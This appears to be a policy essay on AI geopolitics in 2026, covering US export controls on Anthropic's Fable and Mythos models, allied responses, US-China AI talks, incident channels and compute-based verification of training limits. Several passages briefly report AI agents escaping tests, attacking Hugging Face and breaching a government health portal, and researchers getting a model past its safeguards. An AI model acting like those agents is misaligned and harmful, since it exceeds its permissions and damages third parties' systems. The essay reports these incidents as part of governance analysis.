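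The restrictions are expensive for the Netherlands, because China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that year that it was getting harder to believe the American-led controls were about national security. He has an interest in selling more machines, but his complaint became more plausible in 2025 and 2026, when the United States approved sales of the H200, a strong AI chip, to China while still asking the Dutch to withhold the machines for making such chips.

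In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to stop its technology from leaving Europe. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the allies learned that Washington could cut off their access to American AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign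 employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Washington let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait for further talks. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

The US government issued the order after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic says several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but if it is right, the order denied allies an American model while they could still download a Chinese one that could find the same flaws. The order also treated a Dutch hospital the same as a Chinese army laboratory, because it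 distinguished only between Americans and everyone else. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks Washington may have wanted to stop Fable's release altogether and used export controls because they were available.

The immediate damage was probably small. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, but it had been on sale for only three days and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available. Losing Mythos was worse for cyber defence because organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, had been using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Chatham House's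 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later.

Allied politicians were alarmed all the same. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She used the episode to argue for a proposed law that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Aura Salla,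 a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were too weak.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but an anonymous source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. At the G7 summit a few days later, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. In India, Sridhar Vembu, the former head of the software company Zoho, wanted the government to ensure that organisations adopted smaller models, including Chinese open-source ones. "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *'This is big': Anthropic disables Mythos, Fable models*.

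A less formal loss of access followed in September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, the *Financial Times* reported. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. One withheld model doesn't establish a policy, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But AISI has no legal right to see any model before release, and a frontier AI bill could have given it that right.

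### Whom people trust

Surveys show that people in many countries trust America somewhat more than China, but don't trust America very much. Between January and April 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 other countries, and it also polled several thousand Americans. Pew asked how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

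Pew asked about regulation, and someone might distrust American regulation because it is too lax while still strongly preferring an American lead to a Chinese one. A German who trusts the EU to regulate AI needn't believe the EU can build it. Pew also interviewed people more than a year before Fable was suspended, so its results can't show how the suspension changed people's minds.

In the same survey, Pew asked a general question about which country posed the greatest threat to the respondent's own, so people may not have been thinking about AI. In Canada, 59% named the United States. China was the most common answer in Japan and Australia, while many Europeans named Russia. Allied governments would find it hard to agree on one ranking of the two AI powers when their voters fear different countries.

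### Staying close to Washington

One option is to accept dependence on America and try to become a favoured customer. In late June, while the Fable order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI components. The EU has also discussed a regular technology dialogue with America, though a Commission spokesman said EU laws were "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf of the UAE's foreign ministry told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed.

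Allies that rely on American AI get the best models without paying to develop them, and most already rely on America for defence. But they risk Washington changing its mind. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration and put off its AI bill, but it lost access to Fable on the same day as everybody else. The Trump administration had also suspended a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025, during a dispute over digital taxes and food standards. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access to Anthropic's models when it chooses.

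### Building their own

Canada is spending public money on an alternative. In October 2026 its government agreed to invest C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses and governments and is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). Carney said he would not let people "we don't know or don't trust" decide the future of AI.

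In the same month, Elon Musk's decision to slow his Starlink satellite internet service over Ukraine badly disrupted Ukrainian military operations, according to a report in *The Guardian* cited in HotNews.ro's *Scut transatlantic împotriva „noilor furtuni”*. A company, like a government, can therefore cut off an ally. Canada has also joined the European supercomputer network, which will let Canadians train models on European machines.

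In December, eight large European companies, including ASML, Mistral and Siemens, promised to cooperate on computing capacity, chip design and industrial AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion. Shamir reports that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, nearly 40 times as much, and still didn't have a model as good as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

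So Europe is very unlikely to reach the frontier soon by this route. It also lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* points out. Cohere's new investors include Nvidia, and European data centres will mostly run on American chips, so even a Canadian or French model depends partly on Washington.

A cheaper aim is to have a good enough model to use when the best one becomes unavailable. Open weights help because nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded, though the developer can stop publishing new versions. The best open models are Chinese, so a country that follows this plan may use more Chinese AI to protect itself from America. That may be acceptable for translating documents, but it would be a poor choice for a defence ministry that can't rule out hidden faults in the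 model.

### Acting together

Shamir and others want middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and India to bargain as a group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Shamir suggests that they share safety tests and accident reports, buy AI jointly, and pool money for large projects, as European governments did for the Eurofighter jet.

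In October, Canada and the EU announced an "Alliance for the Future" that will cover critical minerals, supply chains and defence, and invited like-minded countries to join. Trump had already called Canada's closer ties to the EU a possible "hostile act" and threatened tariffs, according to Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership, wider alliance*.

The group's bargaining power comes mostly from hardware. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Japanese materials, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. Shamir also thinks Europe could host data centres for American labs, which are short of computing capacity, and that the labs would then have more to lose from a ban. A reader commented on his article that the June order applied to foreigners working inside American labs, so the power to cut off access comes from American law and would extend to a data centre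 in Finland. Hosting would mean a ban did the United States more harm, but Washington could still impose one.

Most of these plans are about getting access to AI. A group that also wanted the United States and China to accept limits on dangerous AI would need influence over both, because slowing only the Americans would help China catch up. The Dutch have already withheld ASML's best machines from China at Washington's request. They could offer to allow the exports in return for Chinese restraint, but they would probably need American permission. A threat to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States would be hard to believe, because the countries making it need American chips and, in most cases, American military protection.

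Access to their markets may be a more realistic source of leverage. The EU could require independent tests for dangerous abilities before any company, American or Chinese, sold a frontier model to its 450 million people. This would extend the AI Act, which already makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks. American labs earn too much in Europe to leave lightly, but a Chinese lab that gives its weights away has less to lose, and the EU would find it very hard to stop Europeans from downloading the model.

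## Can the United States and China agree limits without trusting each other?

Canada, Japan and the Europeans can press for limits on AI, but only the American and Chinese governments can impose them on most of the companies that build frontier models. So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but neither has agreed to slow down AI development.

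### From Geneva to Mythos

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on the dangers of AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. A large American delegation went to Geneva for the talks the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

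Sullivan thinks the talks failed because Chinese leaders believed in AGI less than Americans did, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who was at the talks for the State Department, doubts that they were so uninterested. He says Chinese researchers watch American AI closely and some have said they may never catch up because they lack compute. A government that is behind has a good reason to avoid limits until it has caught up, whatever it thinks of the danger. The Chinese delegates would probably have behaved the same way whichever explanation is true, so their behavior in Geneva doesn't show who is right.

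In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, though it is often described as keeping AI out of nuclear command. AI could still interpret the radar warnings that a president has a few minutes to act on. Neither country can inspect the other's systems to see whether it is keeping the promise. That may not matter much, because neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so neither gains much by cheating.

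Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. A centre at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

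Some Chinese commentators also saw the American request for talks as a sign of weakness. They said Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). The tests of Chinese models don't support that explanation, but it gives Beijing a reason to demand large concessions.

### What each side says it agreed

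Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

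According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The remark was presumably aimed at the chip controls.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their next meeting to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said Americans should "harbour no illusions" about the differences between the two systems.

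Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and the two countries to coordinate against its risks, but didn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement.

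| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | People control the decision to use them | The same |
| Regular talks on AI, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of methods for testing models, November 2026 | Bessent expected it | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | A human is always involved | AI should stay under human control |

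None of these is a treaty, and either government could drop all of them without breaking a law. Udinmwen's main complaint in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) is that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.

Even Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions he means. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. A missile attack on a port is major, but a drone that picks its own target in a trench may not be. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council worries that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will simply follow the machine's recommendation. The Pentagon also spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic over a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. If it won't accept that restriction from a supplier, Chinese generals have reason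 to wonder whether it would accept a similar one from China.

The next chance for a written agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). At the start of December, neither government had announced an agreed text on AI for the meeting.

### What the incident channel needs

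An incident channel could help most when a government doesn't know whether it is under attack. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company, China might reasonably suspect the American military. A quick message explaining that the agents had escaped from a test could stop China from retaliating.

To send that message, Washington would have to know about the escape. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to share with each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites without permission. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent already breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects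 a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A crisis line also helps only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who talked every week would probably be more useful in a crisis than a line between ministers who are angry with each other.

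The government receiving a warning may not believe it, because a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could also blame an escaped agent. The sender could support its account by sharing the agent's logs, but those might reveal how its best models work. So even this modest agreement raises the main problem of arms control, which is how to prove something to a rival without revealing secrets.

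### Counting chips

A limit on AI development has to apply to something inspectors can measure. They can't directly measure how dangerous a model is, since tests are imprecise and a lab could hide its best model. Most proposals instead limit compute, which is easier to check because advanced chips are physical objects, few factories can make them, and thousands of them in one place use a lot of electricity.

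The amount of compute in a training run is roughly

calculations = chips × speed × share of that speed in use × time

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a lab gets 40% of that, one chip does about 1.25 × 10²² calculations in a year. Suppose a treaty banned any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, which is about one and a half times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. To break the limit within a year, a cheat would need

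10²⁶ / (1.25 × 10²²) = 8,000 chips

They would use around 11 megawatts, including cooling, which is no more than a medium-sized factory uses. Smugglers may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. If those chips were as fast as H200s, they could complete 17 such runs a year. A treaty would therefore need a record of existing chips as well as new ones.

Governments could limit the number of chips, the size of data centres or the size of each training run. A limit on chips would be the easiest to check but also the most expensive, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Beijing would have particular reason to object to it, since it wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. A limit on training runs would leave those uses alone, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

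Training usually requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers does not. One proposal is to let chips communicate quickly only within small groups, so that they could run a finished model but not train a big new one. This restriction is less reliable than it used to be, because labs now do much of their later training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

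### Inspecting without stealing secrets

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check a training run without taking the model away. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the lab would keep a record of its training data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask the lab to show which declared run each fingerprint came from. To check the answer, they would repeat a small part of the training and see whether it produced the same fingerprint.

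The number of chips they have to check is fairly small. If a lab uses 1% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The inspectors could repeat the training on a sealed computer that reported only whether the fingerprints matched, so the lab would not have to give them its model. But both countries would have to trust that computer and the software that saves the fingerprints. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and switched off remotely. Nvidia said the chip had no such feature. Chinese officials will not rely on a monitoring system designed only by Americans, nor will Americans rely on one designed by Huawei.

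| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centres are and roughly how big | Works now, but can't show what the chips are doing |
| Records of chip production and sales | Where most new chips went | Works in part, since smuggled chips go missing |
| Visits and interviews with staff | Undeclared equipment or projects | Routine for nuclear sites, untried between these two countries for AI |
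| Timing a chip's replies to a known server | The greatest distance the chip could be from the server | Feasible, but untested against a determined government |
| Fingerprints of training runs | Whether a declared run is genuine | Untested on a frontier model |
| Monitors attached to chips | Whether a data centre is training or serving customers | Mostly designs and early prototypes |

The timing method relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds therefore can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would show that a chip sold to Malaysia hadn't gone to Shanghai, but it wouldn't show who was renting it.

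Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed these methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and recommended using several independent ones, so that a country would have to defeat them all to cheat. They also warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test most of the technology. Under a treaty signed in Miami, the two countries could therefore count and visit each other's large data centres, but they couldn't reliably verify what every large group of chips was computing.

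### Better methods weaken the limit

Cheating also gets easier every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. If this continues, someone will need to hide fewer chips each year to build, with a year of training, a model as good as one trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

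| Time for the required compute to halve | Chips needed now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8,000 | about 290 | about 10 |
| 8 months | 8,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 14 months | 8,000 | about 2,400 | about 740 |

Satellites cannot detect 125 chips. A treaty could lower its limit as methods improve, but at the eight-month halving rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall below 2 × 10²⁴ within four years. That is less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, so the limit would soon apply to many more companies and perhaps universities.

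The table may overstate the problem. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on compute would probably slow the improvements too. And in four years, a cheat with 125 chips would have only a model as good as today's. If today's models are tolerable and the danger comes from much stronger ones, the limit would still prevent most of the danger. The prospects are worse if AI takes over the research, because better methods could then arrive much faster.

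The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence soon, tried to deal with this in a draft treaty in 2025. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitors groups of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, and restricts research into more efficient training. The research restrictions would be the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can think of a better method without needing anything as visible as a data centre's power line.

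So compute limits could probably work for several years but not indefinitely. That might be long enough to make progress on safety, and governments could use the time to build better monitors.

### How inspectors caught missiles without trust

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

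Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Because neither government trusted the other, inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to many of the sites at short notice. The treaty allowed 20 of these return visits a year at first and ten a year by the end.

The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk posed a problem very similar to the one with AI chips. It had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory gates and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile inside its container, which was enough to tell the two types apart but showed little else. The governments still argued over how much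 the X-rays revealed. At missile bases, inspectors used neutron detectors to check that a container held a missile with one warhead, like the SS-25, rather than three, like the SS-20.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and the first Trump administration also complained that China, which had never signed it, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

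This history is encouraging about inspection. Two hostile states let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories, and they found measurements that distinguished a legal object from an illegal one without revealing much more. Cheating did eventually occur, but the main alleged violation dates from after inspections ended, and American intelligence still detected it.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation, but whether a chip broke an AI agreement would depend on what it was being used for. AI models can also be copied onto a memory stick, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. However, very few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could monitor production much as they did at the Votkinsk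 missile plant.

### If somebody cheats

Inspection is useful only if the honest side can do something with the result. The simplest response to cheating is to start developing AI at full speed again. Suppose both countries have stopped and China secretly restarts. If L is America's lead in months, d the time it takes to catch China and r the time America needs to restart, the remaining lead is at least

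L − (d + r)

If America had a seven-month lead and took four months to detect Chinese cheating and two more to restart its labs, it would still be a month ahead. It could therefore accept fairly imperfect inspections as long as it kept its labs ready to resume work.

China is more vulnerable to cheating than America is. If America cheated for the same six months, its lead would grow from seven months to 13. So China should want the stricter inspections, although it has usually been more reluctant than America to let foreigners into sensitive sites. An agreement might have to offer China something in return, such as more chips for hospitals and factories, while keeping both countries under the same limit on training.

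The threat to restart is a weaker deterrent if the labs have dispersed their staff or if cheating gives one side a sudden leap in ability. Governments could also agree in advance on other penalties, such as cutting off chips or access to markets, because a penalty that both sides must negotiate after the cheating is discovered will probably come too late.

### Who wants what

Anthropic wants America to negotiate from a commanding lead. Bessent also says keeping that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Remler warns that China has often claimed to be behind to get concessions, and American officials now think earlier agreements on trade and hacking worked out badly for American companies. A lead gives Washington something to offer, such as chips, but America was also ahead at Geneva, and those talks achieved nothing. A country comfortably ahead may also see no need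 to negotiate. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

Others want limits now because they think neither country is safe alone. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an international convention and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter all make this argument. MacAskill proposes that governments meet to write new rules once AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Nobody would have to give up anything until the danger is plain, but by then there may be only months left to build an inspection system.

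Some American politicians want limits sooner. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this couldn't wait until 2027. Neither explained how to get China to do the same.

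Many China specialists prefer to start with accidents and terrorism. Chris McGuire, who wants to keep the chip controls, thinks September's modest results may be nearly as much as relations currently allow. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the risk of non-state groups getting cyber and biological weapons.

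The second item, keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, would restrict Moonshot and Z.ai much more than OpenAI, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Washington could make the agreement fairer by offering concessions on runaway agents, where most known incidents are American.

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it. His objection to global regulation doesn't rule out a deal with Xi alone, which would be no more globalist than a trade agreement.

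Beijing rejects any arrangement that would keep it behind, and says the United Nations should have the central role. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed that the BRICS group share open-source models and a cloud platform. A UN resolution China proposed in 2024 also focused on helping poorer countries build up their AI.

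These ideas are popular with countries that don't have much AI, and they help Chinese companies find customers. They would do almost nothing to limit a dangerous training run in either country. Negotiating inspections among more than 190 governments would also be slow, when at first the inspections need to cover only two countries. But America and China would eventually need others to join, because otherwise a lab could move its work to a country that hadn't signed.

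### Would China cheat?

China's record of keeping such agreements is mixed. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments wouldn't steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw less of this hacking for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement included no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

China's record on the ozone layer is more useful for judging a treaty that can be checked. The Montreal Protocol bans CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where companies seem to have been making or using the gas illegally. Outsiders could detect the cheating without China's permission. Once it became public, Beijing cracked down and the emissions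 fell sharply.

Local cheating like this is likely with AI too, because a company might hide chips from its own government. Cheating by the state would be harder to find. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which also had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make the weapons.

Beijing can make the same complaint about Washington. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which China had also signed, in 2018, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to its terms. Washington has also changed its rules on chip exports to China so often that a promise to supply chips would need some protection against reversal by the next president.

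The evidence therefore supports assuming that either side might cheat if nobody could tell, which is a reason to insist on inspection and avoid promises that nobody can check. But it doesn't justify expecting either side to cheat under a treaty that would probably expose it, particularly if both governments had come to fear the same accident.

### Is Beijing waiting to be asked?

When the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI at Geneva, the Chinese delegates changed the subject. That doesn't fit the more hopeful claim that China would accept limits if only America proposed them. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear weapons because Washington was selling arms to Taiwan. It could easily suspend a future AI agreement for a similar reason.

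But Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face have made the danger look less theoretical since Geneva, and China's regulator now talks about loss of control. Xi has raised human control of AI at two summits. Some leading Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in calling for international red lines on AI, though the Chinese scientists advise their government and don't speak for it.

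Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious offer, because it hasn't had one. Washington has asked for talks on safety while tightening the chip rules, most recently three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government has ever offered to stop its own largest training runs if the other stopped too and both accepted inspectors. Mistrust alone could explain why, as in the assurance game described earlier.

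The two governments could learn more about each other without committing to a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but they spent years arguing about whether instruments could measure an explosion accurately. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring equipment to one of its test sites and measure an explosion there. The limit came into force in 1990, with new rules for checking it.

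In Miami, Trump and Xi could order a similar experiment with computers. Each country would offer one ordinary data centre with no secret models, and the other's engineers would try to tell whether it was training a model or serving customers.
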